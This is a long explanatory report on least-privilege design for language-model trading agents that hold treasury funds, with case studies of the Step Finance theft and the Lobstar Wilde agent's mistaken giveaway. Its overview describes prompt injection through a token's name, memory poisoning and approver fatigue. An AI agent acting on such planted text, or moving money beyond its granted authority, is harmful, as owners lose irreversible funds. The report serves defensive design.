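# Excessive permissions and least-privilege design for AI trading agents with access to treasury funds

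## How a trading agent gets control of money, and what least privilege limits

A trading agent is a program in which a large language model chooses trades or payments and calls software tools to carry them out. Typical jobs are rebalancing a portfolio, swapping one digital token for another, and managing a treasury, meaning the funds an organisation or project holds for its own use, not customers' deposits. The agent needs authority over the money, usually in the form of a cryptographic key or an account credential. The extent of that authority largely determines how much the owner loses if the agent errs, someone deceives it, or a thief steals its credential. Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program should hold only the authority its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

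### From the model's decision to settlement

Suppose an agent manages a treasury held in a dollar stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, and decides to buy $10,000 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, divides the agent's path to that ledger into six stages: observe, reason, plan, authorise, execute and verify.

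The agent collects prices, balances and any text relevant to the decision, and the model interprets them and picks an action. The model cannot change the ledger directly because it only produces text. Part of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a function such as "swap" and gives its arguments: which token to sell, which to buy, how much to trade, and the minimum amount to receive. Ordinary software reads the call and builds a transaction from it. For a swap, the transaction instructs a smart contract that operates an exchange. A smart contract is a program that the blockchain stores and runs.

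In a well-built system, the transaction next goes to the policy layer, the code outside the model that accepts or refuses each transaction the agent proposes. If it passes, a signer holding a private key adds a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only a holder of the key can feasibly produce. The software then broadcasts the signed transaction, which often waits in a public queue until one of the network's computers includes it in a block. The network later treats the block as final, and the agent's software compares the new balances with those the transaction was meant to produce.

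Any check that the owner wants a trade therefore has to happen before the transaction is signed. The network verifies that the signature is valid, that the account has the funds and that the contract's conditions hold, but it has no information about whether the owner wanted the trade. Afterwards, there is no operator who can reverse it, because new entries only extend the ledger and removing a finalised one would break the rules that keep the network's computers in agreement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies, along with the ability to open accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. The owner gets the money back only if the recipient signs a new transfer, and the owner may not know who the recipient is.

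There are partial exceptions. A sender can sometimes replace a transaction that is still waiting in the queue, and a stablecoin issuer or an exchange may freeze funds that come within its control. Some secondary networks built on Ethereum impose a challenge period, typically seven days, before funds can leave for the main chain. But challenges only correct transactions that the network computed wrongly, so they cannot reverse a mistaken payment with a valid signature.

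### Owner keys, exchange keys and delegated keys

The crudest way to equip an agent is to give it the owner key, which is the signing key, or set of keys, that can move all the funds and change every permission. An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key and no further rules. Algithami describes such a key as a bearer asset, because whoever holds it has control. The owner cannot cancel a stolen key and can only try to move the funds to a new account before the thief does. The owner also cannot hand over just a small part of the key's authority. Organisations often reduce these problems with a multisignature wallet, which moves funds only when a set number of separate keys have signed. An agent that holds one key in a wallet requiring two signatures can propose a payment but cannot make it alone.

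An exchange API key lets a program send orders to one customer's account on a centralised exchange. The exchange holds its customers' assets and tracks their balances in its own database, so it can restrict what a key permits and can cancel the key. The most important permission is the right to withdraw. Anyone holding a key with this right can send the balance to an outside blockchain address, where the exchange cannot recall it. Without this right, the assets stay on the exchange, which is much safer, but a thief can still use the key to buy a thinly traded token at an inflated price while selling that token from his own account. This moves the victim's money to the thief without a withdrawal from the victim's account.

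A delegated key lets an agent act only within stated permissions, and the owner can revoke it. On a blockchain this usually requires a smart account, a wallet that is itself a smart contract and can run checks before it acts. Under ERC-4337, the main Ethereum standard for such accounts, the agent signs a request with its delegated key and an intermediary submits the request to a shared contract. That contract calls the validation code in the owner's account, and the request runs only if the code approves it. The code can check the destination, function, amount, frequency and date, and in some systems the individual parameters of a call. Because the funds stay in the owner's account, the owner can revoke the key by changing a setting, without moving any money.

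The policy layer can also run off the blockchain, at the signer. In threshold signing, several parties hold shares of one key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce a signature. One party can be a policy service that refuses to help sign transactions that break the rules. Algithami notes that the service has a veto only if its share is mandatory; if the other parties can reach the minimum without it, its policy is only advisory. Another arrangement keeps the key in an isolated hardware module that signs only transactions that pass its checks. Off-chain rules can use more context and change faster than on-chain code, but the owner has to trust whoever runs them.

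All these arrangements place the decisive check outside the language model. Allen and colleagues argue for this in general terms in their survey. They predict that AI developers' usual defence, guardrails on the model's inputs and outputs, will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, but the structure of a signed transaction supports it, because a filter that stops most bad instructions still leaves the full balance exposed to any it misses.

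### Least privilege and its five questions

In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles*, the slides of a university lecture on computer security. The sixth principle, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. A second is that fewer programs need an audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Neither reason depends on the program being malicious or on anyone being able to predict what it will do, so the principle carries over easily to a language model.

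Other principles on the same list also apply to the design of a policy layer. Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless it is explicitly permitted. An allowlist does this by naming the only recipients, assets, contracts or functions the agent may use. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks a legitimate transaction and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden items lets a bad transaction through, perhaps unnoticed. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, so a spending limit on one route to the signer does little to restrict the agent if it has another route. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different parties, and multisignature wallets are based on this principle.

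Applied to money, least privilege comes down to five questions.

1. Which actions may the agent take? Swapping two named tokens is one answer. Borrowing, moving funds to another blockchain and letting other contracts spend the treasury's tokens are separate actions, and each needs its own justification.
2. How much may it move, per transaction and over time? A limit per transaction restrains little by itself, since the agent can repeat the transaction.
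3. To whom may the money go?
4. Until when does the authority last?
5. Who can change the answers? If the agent can raise its own limit or add a recipient, the other four answers give no protection.

Hierarchical control, a term from the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, is a sound answer to the fifth question. Under this scheme, another authorisation controls changes to the record of each authorisation. For an agent, that controlling authorisation should stay with the owner key, which the agent cannot access.

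| | Owner key | Exchange key with withdrawals | Exchange key, trading only | Delegated key under a policy layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions | All | Trades and withdrawals | Trades | Those on the allowlist |
| How much | Everything | The whole exchange account, unless the exchange sets a limit | No withdrawals, but trading losses can consume the account | Up to the stated caps |
| To whom | Anyone | Any address, unless the exchange restricts them | Any counterparty in the market | Recipients and contracts on the allowlist |
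| Until when | Until the funds move elsewhere | Until someone cancels the key | Until someone cancels the key | Until expiry or revocation |
| Who can change this | Whoever holds the key | Whoever controls the account login | Whoever controls the account login | Whoever holds the owner key |

The last column describes a delegated key whose owner has answered all five questions narrowly, which owners often fail to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites evidence from ordinary computing. One vendor's analysis of cloud systems found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub found that 99.8% were over-privileged. Agents add to the problem by choosing more powerful tools than they need. In a test across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 language-model agents did this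 in over 30% of cases. None of these figures concerns treasuries, so they show a general pattern but not how common it is among trading agents.

People tend to give agents excessive permissions because an agent's needs vary from task to task, and a permission set that covers every task grants more than any single task needs. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small baseline of authority and letting it obtain more through short leases that expire automatically and draw on a limited budget. They acknowledge open questions about the design and have not yet shown how well it works in practice.

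### What starts a loss and what sets its size

A trading agent can expose a treasury to losses in several ways. The agent may make a mistake, such as misreading the number of decimal places in a token amount. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that is written so the agent will treat it as an instruction. Algithami describes an attacker who hides such text in a token's name, which the agent reads when it looks up the token's details. In memory injection, an attacker puts false content into the agent's stored memory, and the agent later treats it as its own record, possibly long after the attacker has gone. A thief may also steal the agent's credential and use it without going through the agent. Finally, the agent may make a bad trading decision even when its data is accurate and no attacker is involved.

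These causes call for different remedies, such as better testing, separating instructions from data, or safer storage of keys. These remedies make a loss less likely, but its size depends on what the credential in use can do. An agent that can pay out 5,000 dollars a day can lose up to that amount in a day, whether through a misplaced decimal point or by following an attacker's instructions.

Someone who steals the owner key can bypass the limits on the delegated key, so those limits describe the whole risk only if the owner key is stored where the agent and its host machine cannot reach it. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause a system to do, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. Effective authority is the right quantity to measure, and it can be much larger than the agent's written permissions.

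### The loss bound for transfers

The loss bound is the most that can be lost through an agent's permissions before the owner revokes them, whatever the agent does. For payments out of the treasury it follows from four numbers. Let B be the reachable balance, including any deposits that arrive before revocation. Let c be the cap on total transfers within any rolling window of length W, for example any 24 hours. Let T be the time from the first improper transfer until revocation takes effect. Then

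loss ≤ min(B, c(⌊T/W⌋ + 1)),

where ⌊T/W⌋ is T/W rounded down to a whole number.

The bound follows from dividing the period from 0 to T, which starts at the first improper transfer, into consecutive stretches of length W. Covering the period takes ⌊T/W⌋ + 1 stretches, the last of which may be incomplete. A rolling cap allows at most c in each stretch, so the total cannot exceed c times the number of stretches. It also cannot exceed B, because the money runs out. An attacker can reach the bound by taking c immediately and c again each time a full window passes.

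If an agent has access to 2 million dollars, with a cap of 5,000 dollars per 24 hours, and its access is revoked after 60 hours, the loss is at most 15,000 dollars: 5,000 at the start, 5,000 after 24 hours and 5,000 after 48. Without a cap, the full 2 million could be lost. Even if the owner revokes access within ten minutes, up to 5,000 dollars can be lost, because a single transaction can use the first window's entire allowance. The cap therefore has to be an amount the owner can afford to lose.

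T includes the time it takes to notice a problem, decide to act, and revoke the agent's access. Revoking an on-chain key is itself a transaction that has to settle. The cap must also apply to the combined total of everything the agent can reach, because five delegated keys with separate caps of c allow five times the loss, as do separate caps of c on five tokens.

Many systems use a fixed reset instead of a rolling window because a counter that returns to zero at midnight is simpler to build. An attacker can then take c at 23:59 and another c at 00:01, for a total of 2c in two minutes under a limit of c per day. Over longer periods, the fixed reset adds at most one allowance, and the bound becomes min(B, c(⌊T/W⌋ + 2)). In the example above that is 20,000 dollars. An owner who must use a fixed reset can restore the short-term protection by halving the cap.

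### The loss bound for swaps

A cap on outgoing transfers is poorly suited to swaps. When an agent exchanges stablecoins for ether and the ether goes to the treasury, the treasury loses only the difference in value between what it gave and what it received. The relevant limit is on slippage, the gap between the expected price of a trade and the price obtained.

If the policy layer refuses any swap that might return, after fees, less than a fraction 1 − s of the value sold, measured at a reference price, then a trade of value v loses at most sv in execution. The total execution loss is at most sV, where V is the turnover, or total value sold. With slippage and fees together held to 1%, a million dollars of turnover can lose up to 10,000 dollars.

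Turnover can far exceed the balance, because the agent can trade the same money back and forth. If it swaps its full balance of $100,000 a hundred times and loses 1% each time, about $36,600 remains, so a slippage limit must be combined with a turnover limit. If the policy layer caps turnover at v per rolling window, the same argument as for transfers shows that V is at most v(⌊T/W⌋ + 1).

A loss of s is a realistic possibility. On public blockchains, other traders can see waiting transactions, and in a sandwich attack one of them buys just before the victim's purchase to push the price up, then sells just after it. Algithami notes that the profit comes mainly from the slippage the victim was willing to accept. The reference price also has to come from a source that neither the agent nor an attacker can influence. If the agent sets its own minimum return from a manipulated quote, a trade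 can satisfy the 1% limit and still lose most of its value.

Two kinds of loss fall outside sV. A token that the agent buys with no slippage can still fall by half. An agent that trades with borrowed money can also lose its collateral after a modest price move, since lending contracts sell the collateral once its value drops below a threshold. Owners have to set separate limits on which assets the agent may hold, how much of each, and whether it may borrow.

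An agent may also grant approvals, which are standing permissions for another contract to take tokens from the treasury. Granting an approval moves no tokens, so a policy layer that counts only transfers counts it as zero. The approval can also remain in force after the owner has revoked the agent's key. The bounds above hold only if the policy layer counts an approval as a transfer of the full approved amount.

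### Levels of agent control

Giving an agent an unconstrained owner key is the most dangerous arrangement, with a loss bound of B. Algithami's rule is that an agent should never hold a long-lived private key in its working memory or files. The survey's classification omits unconstrained owner keys and starts with an agent that has no authority over funds.

At the first level, read-only analytics, the agent analyzes blockchain data and reports to people. It can still cause a loss if someone acts on false data it passes on. At the second level, intent generation, the agent prepares a transaction, simulates the result on a copy of the blockchain's current state, and leaves the signing to a human. This safeguard depends on how carefully the human reviews each transaction. Algithami describes an attacker who sends approvers repeated harmless-looking requests until they stop reading closely, and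 Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent.

The third level, delegated execution, gives the agent the delegated key, restricted by a policy layer. Algithami calls its main benefit "bounded loss under compromise", and the formulas above calculate that bound. The risk shifts to the policy. For example, an allowlist that names a contract but not the permitted functions may let the agent call a function that nobody intended to allow.

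The fourth level is autonomous signing, in which the agent transacts at speed without approval of each action. Algithami is not entirely consistent about its limits. He or she describes the agent's authority as full but constrained by policy in one table, then refers to minimal constraints on individual transactions in a later comparison. The loss bound still applies if caps are enforced, but without them this level is close to the unconstrained key. The fifth level, multi-agent workflows, splits the work among agents that propose, check and execute, and requires a quorum before money moves. This guards against the failure of one agent, provided the others do not fail in the same way. That is hard to guarantee if they all run on the same underlying model and read the same poisoned text.

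Algithami advises starting at the second or third level for significant sums, although the survey also lists treasury management as a typical use of the fourth. Some widely known software doesn't offer this choice. In Algithami's comparison of 20 systems, based on public documentation, the blockchain tools for LangChain, a general framework for building agents, and a cryptocurrency version of the autonomous agent AutoGPT could sign transactions but had no documented policy controls. An owner who connects such an agent to a treasury has to add the policy layer separately.

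## The Step Finance theft and the claim that AI agents enlarged it

Several articles on agent security attribute the theft from Step Finance's treasury on 31 January 2026 to the excessive permissions of AI trading agents. Step Finance said that thieves had compromised its executives' devices. An owner choosing a permission design needs to know which explanation is right, because limits on an agent can contain the damage if the agent is misused but have no effect on a thief who holds the owner key.

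### What happened on 31 January 2026

Step Finance, founded in 2021, ran a dashboard that showed users their holdings across services on the Solana blockchain. It also owned SolanaFloor, a news site, and Remora Markets, which issued tokens backed by company shares. Step Finance held a large part of its treasury in SOL, Solana's native currency, and had staked that SOL. Staking means assigning tokens to a validator, one of the computers that process the network's transactions, in return for rewards.

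On the day of the theft, Step Finance (2026) announced that "a sophisticated actor" had compromised several treasury wallets through "a well known attack vector", which it did not identify. In a 2 February statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026), the company put the loss at about $40 million and called it "a result of our executive team's devices being compromised".

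CertiK, a blockchain security company, had traced 261,854 SOL out of the treasury. Cryptonews' *$30M Stolen as Step Finance Treasury Wallets Compromised* (2026) quotes CertiK's finding that the SOL "has been withdrawn after stake authorization had been transferred" to an unknown address. Rekt's *Step Finance*, an anonymous article on a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, adds the identifiers of the unstaking transaction and the main withdrawal, which moved 261,932 SOL. Most of the money then sat in the attacker's second wallet.

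Nobody has published how the thieves got from the devices to the wallets. Halborn, a blockchain security firm, suggested on 3 February that they may have copied private keys from the devices or installed malware that tricked executives into approving malicious transactions. Both possibilities are inferences from Step Finance's brief statement, and they would call for different safeguards.

Step Finance recovered about $3.7 million in Remora tokens and $1 million in other positions. It credited the recovery to its partners and to the protections in Token22, a Solana token standard with optional features that let an issuer freeze tokens or take them back from a holder. The company did not say which feature it used. SOL, which made up the largest part of the loss, has no issuer that could freeze it or take it back.

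The company then looked for new funding or a buyer and found neither. Greig's *Crypto platform Step Finance shutting down after $40 million theft* reports that on 23 February the company announced the immediate end of all its operations, including SolanaFloor and Remora. Its STEP token had already lost 93% of its price within a day of the theft. The Block's *Step Finance shuts down following $40 million security breach* (2026) reports a planned buyback for STEP holders and a redemption process for holders of Remora tokens. Remora said that its tokens remained fully backed. The stolen Remora tokens had come from the treasury of Step Finance, which had been Remora's largest liquidity provider, supplying tokens for others to trade against.

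### Why the loss figures differ

Published values for the stolen SOL range from $27.3 million to $30 million, mostly because they use different prices. For 261,854 SOL, the lower figure implies about $104 per token and the higher one about $115. Live Bitcoin News' *Step Finance Confirms Unauthorized SOL Transfers Following Security Incident* used a price near $110 to get $29 million, close to CertiK's estimate of $28.9 million.

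The company's $40 million figure includes assets other than SOL. Invezz's *Solana DeFi platform Step Finance shuts down after hack* (2026) gives $27 million to $30 million for the SOL and nearly $40 million for all assets. Rekt argues that the on-chain evidence shows a single theft of SOL and that the other $13 million appears only in the company's press release. But Rekt also reports the recovery of stolen Remora tokens, which were not SOL, so the thieves must have taken other assets too. If the other recovered positions were not SOL either, the recoveries explain $4.7 million of the gap and leave roughly $5 million to $8 million with no public breakdown.

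### What Solana's stake and withdraw authorities allow

Staked SOL is held in a stake account, which has two authorities. The stake authority can assign the SOL to a validator, end that assignment, and split or merge stake accounts. The withdraw authority can send SOL to any address once it is no longer staked. It can also reassign either role, while the stake authority can reassign only its own. One key often holds both roles by default, but an owner can separate them at no cost.

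Solana divides time into epochs of about two days, and unstaked SOL normally becomes available at the end of the epoch in which its owner unstakes it, so the wait can be anything from a few minutes to about two days. Rekt describes the theft as taking ninety minutes but gives no timestamps. That duration is possible if an epoch ended during the attack, or if the thieves had unstaked the SOL earlier and the ninety minutes cover only the rest of the theft.

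A stake account can also have a lockup, which blocks withdrawals until a set date unless a separate key, called the custodian, also signs. Until that date, transferring the withdraw authority to a new key also requires the custodian's signature. The lockup does not restrict staking or unstaking.

This division of powers is a ready-made form of least privilege. Suppose an agent had held only the stake authority over Step Finance's 261,854 SOL, and an attacker had taken full control of the agent. The attacker could have assigned the SOL to a validator that keeps all the rewards, or unstaked it so that it earned nothing. The attacker could also have transferred the stake authority to someone else, though the owner could have used the withdraw authority to take it back. But the attacker could not have sent any SOL to their own wallet. At an illustrative reward rate of 6% a year, the holding earns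 about 43 SOL a day, or about $4,700 at $110 per token. A week of undetected abuse would have cost about $33,000 in lost rewards, compared with the $29 million the thieves took.

The same rules apply to CertiK's finding. A new wallet that received only the stake authority could not have withdrawn anything. The thieves must also have controlled the withdraw authority, either by transferring both roles or by signing the withdrawal with the original key. Transferring both would have helped them, because Step Finance could not then have restaked the SOL before the epoch ended or withdrawn it before they did.

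### Where the claim about AI agents comes from

Beam AI, which sells software for building agents, makes the claim in *5 Real AI Agent Security Breaches in 2026* (2026), and Spark, which sells infrastructure for cryptocurrency wallets, makes it in *AI Wallets Under Attack* (2026). Both articles are undated. Two software engineers also make the claim, Noda in *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* and Wang (2026) in *AI Agents Expose Crypto Wallet Security Gap*. DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services that run on smart contracts. All four writers blame excessive permissions but disagree about what happened.

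| | How the SOL left the treasury | Losses | Who shared API keys, at 45.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam AI | Thieves compromised executives' devices, then agents moved the SOL without human approval | $27–30 million in the text, $40 million in the heading | "DeFi teams" |
| Spark | Attackers planted false instructions in the agents' stored memory | About $45 million across several platforms | "Affected teams", according to an unnamed investigation |
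| Noda | Agents made unauthorised transfers in an "AI-assisted breach" | About $40 million, plus a separate $45 million exploit | No figure |
| Wang | Thieves compromised executives' devices and exploited agents that automated treasury operations | About $40 million, plus $5 million from scams on Coinbase users | "Teams surveyed" |

The earliest dated versions are from April 2026, at least two months after the theft. Noda's article is from 12 April, and that month the exchange KuCoin published a blog post in which the agents acted after the thieves had compromised the devices. Wang cites research from April and Spark describes an event in May, so neither can be much earlier than these. Beam AI's article mentions Step Finance's shutdown, so it could date from any time after 23 February and may be the first. The order of publication doesn't show who copied from whom.

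None of these writers supports the claim about agents with a company statement, a named investigator or a transaction. Spark mentions an investigation but not who conducted it. Every version gives the same quantity of SOL as CertiK, whose finding contains nothing about agents. Wang also values the 261,000 SOL at about $40 million, or $153 per token, when SOL was trading near $110. Wang mistakenly applied the company's total for all assets to the SOL alone.

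The 45.6% figure comes from a general survey by Gravitee, a software company, and is unrelated to the theft. Another Beam AI article, *AI Agent Security in 2026* (2026), gives it as the share of organisations that rely on shared API keys for authentication between agents. Wang's wording is close to this, but Beam AI's article on breaches applies the figure to decentralised-finance teams, and Spark's article applies it to the victims of the theft. Spark's version is also implausible because it names three affected platforms, and 45.6% cannot be a rounded share of any group smaller than 57.

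Sources give three incompatible explanations for the "$45 million" figure. Spark presents it as the combined loss of several platforms hit by poisoned agent memory, including SolanaFloor and Remora. But SolanaFloor was a news site that closed along with its parent company, and no report from the time describes a theft from it. Wang reaches the same total by adding $5 million of impersonation scams, which took money by deceiving people. Noda attributes the figure to a different attack, in which false price data led agents into bad trades, and lists Step Finance separately. Noda doesn't identify any transaction or any protocol that lost the money, and dates the attack to early 2026 in one passage and to April in another. The figure therefore can't be used to measure losses through AI agents.

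No known statement by Step Finance, CertiK or Halborn attributes any of the transfers to an AI agent, and neither do the news reports from the weeks after the theft. The closest is a list of possible causes in Live Bitcoin News, which includes "faulty permissions" and leaked private keys but does not mention agents. Rekt's *Blockchain Security Brief* of 10 February covered both the theft and the dangers of AI agents, but it blamed the theft on the executives' infected laptops.

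This does not prove that no agent was involved. A signature on the ledger identifies the key that signed, but not whether a person, a simple script or a language model requested the signature. The company's internal logs could show which it was, but the company has not released any. Still, stolen or misused executive keys explain everything CertiK saw. It would also be odd for a trading agent doing its ordinary job to transfer control of the stake to an unknown wallet, and any agent would have needed the withdraw authority to make the withdrawal. The claim is unsupported on the present evidence, so the theft shouldn't count as a loss caused by an AI agent.

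### What limits on an agent could have done

The design question matters under both accounts. Suppose first that the articles are right and Step Finance's agents could send SOL anywhere. An allowlist of recipients would have blocked the theft, since the SOL went to a wallet the company had never used. A cap of 1,000 SOL in any 24 hours, with revocation after 30 hours, would have limited the loss to at most 2,000 SOL, or about $220,000. Both limits would work equally well against a stolen agent credential and against the poisoned memory in Spark's version.

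However, Beam AI's and Wang's accounts both begin with compromised executive devices. If those devices also held the owner key, or the login for changing the agents' settings, the thieves could have raised the cap or added their own wallet to the allowlist. Whether the limits would have held depends on where Step Finance kept that key or login, which it has never disclosed.

Suppose the company's account is right and the thieves copied the owner key. They could prepare a withdrawal on their own computer, sign it with the stolen key and send it straight to the network. An off-chain policy layer would never receive this transaction, because it checks only the requests that the agent sends to a signer. Limits written into an on-chain account would not help either if the owner key can remove them. The thieves could empty the treasury while the agent's cap stayed at 1,000 SOL a day, and revoking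 the agent's key would not stop them. Step Finance could therefore have lost the same amount with a perfectly restricted agent or with no agent at all.

### Multiple signatures, delays and cold storage

Preventing theft of the owner key depends on how the owner stores and uses it. The owner could give the withdraw authority to a multisignature wallet, but Step Finance may already have done so. The Merkle's *Step Finance Confirms Major Treasury Breach On Solana* states that the funds were in multisignature wallets, but it gives no source. However, an analysis by Piotr Rzonsowski, which Rekt summarises, lists single points of failure among the company's weaknesses, and Halborn recommends multisignature wallets as a remedy. The company's reference to "devices" fits either possibility. If one key controlled each wallet, requiring signatures from uninfected devices would probably have stopped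 thieves with copied keys. If several keys were already necessary, the thieves obtained enough of them, and adding more signers would have helped only if their devices were harder to compromise.

The signers' independence matters more than their number. A single attack may compromise three laptops that belong to the same executive team, run the same software and receive the same messages. A safer arrangement gives the keys to people with different roles, stores them on dedicated devices, and keeps at least one essential key outside the company.

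Several signers can also approve the same fraudulent transaction. In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit after a malicious update to the signing interface made the transfer look legitimate, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Drift, a trading platform on Solana, lost about $280 million after attackers duped its security council into approving transactions weeks before they took effect, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026). The attackers used a durable nonce, a Solana feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely instead of letting it expire within minutes. If malware deceived Step Finance's executives in a similar way, which is Halborn's second possibility, requiring more signatures would have helped only if some signers had checked the transaction on a clean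 device.

A time delay gives the owner a chance to catch what the signers missed. A large withdrawal would have to wait on-chain for, say, 48 hours, during which a separate key could cancel it. The delay has to start when the transaction becomes publicly visible. If it started at signing, it could run out before anyone outside the attack knew about a transaction like those in the Drift theft. Someone also has to be watching, and Rzonsowski criticises Step Finance for having no monitoring outside working hours. Solana's wait for unstaked SOL is a poor substitute, since it can last only minutes and a thief with the withdraw authority can shut the owner out.

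A lockup with an independent custodian would have protected the staked SOL better. Even with the withdraw authority, the thieves would have needed the custodian's signature to withdraw the SOL or make the new authority permanent before the lockup date. The treasury would still have earned staking rewards. The company would also have needed the custodian for its own withdrawals, but it could have kept a smaller unlocked account for running costs. Whether this was practical depends on how much of the SOL it expected to spend soon, which is not public.

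Halborn suggests that cold storage, which keeps a key on a device that never connects to the internet, might have prevented the theft. Solana makes this unusually convenient for a staked treasury because it separates the stake authority from the withdraw authority. The owner can keep the stake authority online for routine work, which an agent could do, and keep the withdraw authority offline until somebody needs to take money out. This would have stopped thieves who could only copy keys from the executives' everyday devices. It would have been much less effective against malware that disguised what the executives were approving, because a person can carry a fraudulent transaction to an offline device and sign it there. Step Finance has not said which of these happened, or whether any of its keys were already offline.

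## Lobstar Wilde: an agent that gave away its whole token balance by mistake

On 22 February 2026, three weeks after the Step Finance theft, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 52,439,283 tokens with a quoted value of about $250,000. It should have sent about $300 worth. Its creator found no stolen key and no prompt injection, so the case tests permission limits against the agent's own mistake. Nearly all the tokens had come from strangers, not the agent's owner, which affects how some of those limits work.

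### What the agent controlled

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, he explains that for weeks the agent could read and write but had no access to money and could talk only to him. Then he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, access to trading protocols, a public account on X, and API keys for web search, book downloads and image analysis. The agent could also edit the file that described its personality. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* adds that its goal was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million and that Pash told it to make no mistakes.

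No published account mentions a limit on the amount, the asset or the recipient, so the agent in effect had an unconstrained owner key. This fitted Pash's advice to developers, reported by SolanaFloor, to shape an agent's personality and motivations and avoid telling it what not to do. A cap in the policy layer would have been compatible with that advice, since it doesn't change the model's instructions, but Pash would have had to add one himself. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), the framework gives agents broad authority to act and has no fine-grained way to separate permissions between tools.

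Soon after the launch, strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent's wallet about 5% of the supply and named the wallet as the recipient of trading fees. The agent began regularly responding to people who begged for money on X by buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending it to them and posting a mocking comment.

### How a crash led to the transfer

OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory in three places: the current conversation, text files that it loads at the start of every session, and a search index over those files. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to the files, then has the model summarise the older messages.

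On the day of the transfer, Pash found that the agent had been inactive for more than six hours. The stored conversation contained a tool call whose name was longer than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected every request that included it. Summarising the conversation also required a request to the model, so it failed with the same error, and the agent never saved its knowledge to the files. Pash had to start a new session.

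The new session loaded the files, which described the agent's personality and tools but not its token balance. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier conversations. The agent relearned its habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but did not learn that its wallet already held about 52 million of them. Pash writes that this knowledge existed only in the session that had crashed. But he also writes that OpenClaw stores conversations in a file and that the agent read the old transcripts, so the balance may have been on disk and the agent may have missed it.

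An X user called treasure David then claimed that his uncle had tetanus and asked for 4 SOL, about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance afterwards. It mistook its entire LOBSTAR balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent all of it.

Simple arithmetic outside the model would have caught this. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it gives the number of tokens bought. A price check would also have caught it, because $300 for 52 million tokens implies a price about 1/37 of the lowest in CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price*.

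Pash understood that a newer version of OpenClaw had fixed the bug behind the crash. OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, its documentation on repairing stored conversations, lists remedies for many malformed records, such as tool calls with no arguments, but none for over-long tool names. Even if the bug is fixed, an agent can lose track of a balance in many other ways.

### Misread balance or decimal error?

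An X user called Branch offered a different explanation on the day of the transfer. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers, and software places the decimal point using a number of decimals fixed for each token. LOBSTAR has six. If the agent's software had used nine, an intended gift of 52,439.283 tokens would have become 52,439,283, a thousand times too many. HodlFM (2026) quotes the post, in which Branch says the stablecoin USDC has nine decimals. On Solana, USDC has six and SOL has nine, so confusion with SOL would fit better. ForkLog (2026) describes Branch's theory as a misreading of a "raw" API response, but reading a raw six-decimal amount as whole tokens would multiply it by a million, giving more than the entire supply.

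The size of the intended gift fits Branch's theory. At the quoted price, 52,439 tokens were worth about $250, close to what the agent usually gave away. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, also reported that the agent sent a thousand times the intended number.

But the transfer emptied the wallet of LOBSTAR tokens, which favours Pash's explanation. If the agent mistook its balance for its purchase, it would naturally send the full balance. If a decimal error multiplied the intended gift by a thousand, the result would match the balance only by coincidence. A larger transfer would have failed for lack of tokens. The decimal-error theory could still hold if the agent's software reduced oversized transfers to the available balance, but nobody has reported that it did.

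Pash also had access to the agent's logs, but he was not a neutral witness, because the publicity raised trading in LOBSTAR and the fees went to his agent's wallet. HodlFM reports that some users suspected a stunt but found no public confirmation of one. Readers can partly check his explanation against the public ledger, which should show a purchase of about $300 of LOBSTAR shortly before the transfer if he is right. On present evidence, his explanation is stronger than the theory that it was a stunt.

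A third explanation, that the agent misunderstood the beggar's request, appears in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Neither Pash nor Branch supports this, since both describe an agent that meant to send a small gift and got the amount wrong.

### What the tokens were worth

Published values for the gift range from $250,000 to Pash's $450,000, mainly because the token's price rose after the transfer. ForkLog valued it at about $250,000 when it was sent and $440,000 when the article was published. The agent's post about the mistake also mentions "a quarter million dollars". HodlFM gives $441,788 as the value at the time of the transfer, but this is probably the later value, because HodlFM's post on X put the gift at $250,000.

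The recipient reportedly sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only about $40,000. A quoted price applies to a small trade, and a large sale pushes the price down as it proceeds. Many blockchain exchanges trade from a pool that holds two assets and keep the product of the two quantities constant. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars' worth of SOL, the quoted price is y/x. Ignoring fees, someone who sells q tokens receives

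yq/(x + q),

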